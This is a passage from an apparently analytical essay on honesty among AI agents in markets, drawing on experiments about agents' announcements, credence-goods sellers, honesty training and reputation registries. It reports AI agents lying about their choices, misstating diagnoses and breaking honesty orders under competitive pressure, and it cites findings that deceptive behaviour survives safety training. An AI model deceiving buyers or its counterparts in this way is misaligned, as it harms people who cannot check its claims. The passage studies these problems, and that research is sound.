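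When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they kept ordering the expensive meal but stopped lying about it. About 90% of their announcements were false in the first round and none by the fourth. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed the same. A market could change in a similar way if sellers kept offering unchecked lists but began to label them honestly. Buyers could then decide what to pay for an unchecked list, which is the only purpose of a penalty for misrepresentation.

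Llama did badly in groups with other models. It tended to believe their announcements and order the cheap meal. In a group with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 points a round, while they earned 2.62 each. The gap didn't close over ten rounds, even though Llama could see what the others had done. The experiment had no registry and no penalty for going against an announcement, which Shi and colleagues leave for future work.

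### Honesty from objectives and training

If agents respond unreliably to penalties, it may be better to make them honest in the first place. Erlei and Meub's results support this view, and they conclude that the efficiency of a market of AI agents depends mainly on social preferences. An agent that won't lie stays honest even when no one can detect a lie, when it has no lasting name, or when it expects no future trade. This is a particular advantage for credence goods, where buyers may never learn that they were cheated and so have nothing to report.

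But the principal writes the instructions, and honesty may cost it money. In Erlei and Meub's 16-round markets without rules, sellers who maximised the combined payoff charged so little that together they lost about $60 per market. Few firms would keep such an agent. Under verifiability, however, fairness-minded sellers earned more than profit-maximising ones, at $0.85 against $0.54 per round without reputation and $1.15 against $0.85 with it. All four sellers in a market had the same instructions, so this doesn't show that a fair seller would do well against selfish competitors.

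These goals also differ somewhat from honesty. A seller that wants an equal split may do an unnecessary full repair to achieve one. Erlei and Meub didn't test a seller that tries to make money but has orders never to misstate a diagnosis or a bill, which is closer to what most buyers want. Sellers can break such orders under pressure, as CARP's merchants often did when their principals also told them to beat the competition.

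Training can instil honesty more deeply than a prompt can. A developer could train a model to refuse to misstate what it sells, whatever its principal asks, and every seller using that model would become more honest at once. Hu and colleagues doubt that this would be reliable. They cite experiments in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training, and a proof that a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour a model has some chance of showing. They also point out that an operator can replace a well-trained configuration with another. Tewolde and colleagues similarly warn that prosocial prompts and moral training both depend on well-meaning users or developers. A principal that wants to lie can choose a less honest model, or retrain one whose weights are public.

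Reputation can give the principal a reason to choose an honest model. Suppose it chooses between a model that always checks its lists and earns $4 a sale, and one that never does and earns $6. With δ at 0.9 and no registry, the honest model is worth $40 over time and the dishonest one $60. If the registry records 30% of lies and buyers permanently avoid recorded liars, the dishonest model is worth about $16, so the principal will choose the honest one. Neither model has to understand the registry or care about its score. If δ is only 0.5, the dishonest model is worth $9.23 and the honest one $8, so a principal that expects to trade briefly will still choose the dishonest one.

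Even then, a trustworthy model could help if buyers can verify that the seller is running it. They would have reason to trust a newcomer, or a seller on its last day, without any record. They would also need to verify the seller's instructions, because adding one sentence about fairness to GPT-5.1's instructions took it from undertreating nearly everyone with a major problem to undertreating almost nobody.
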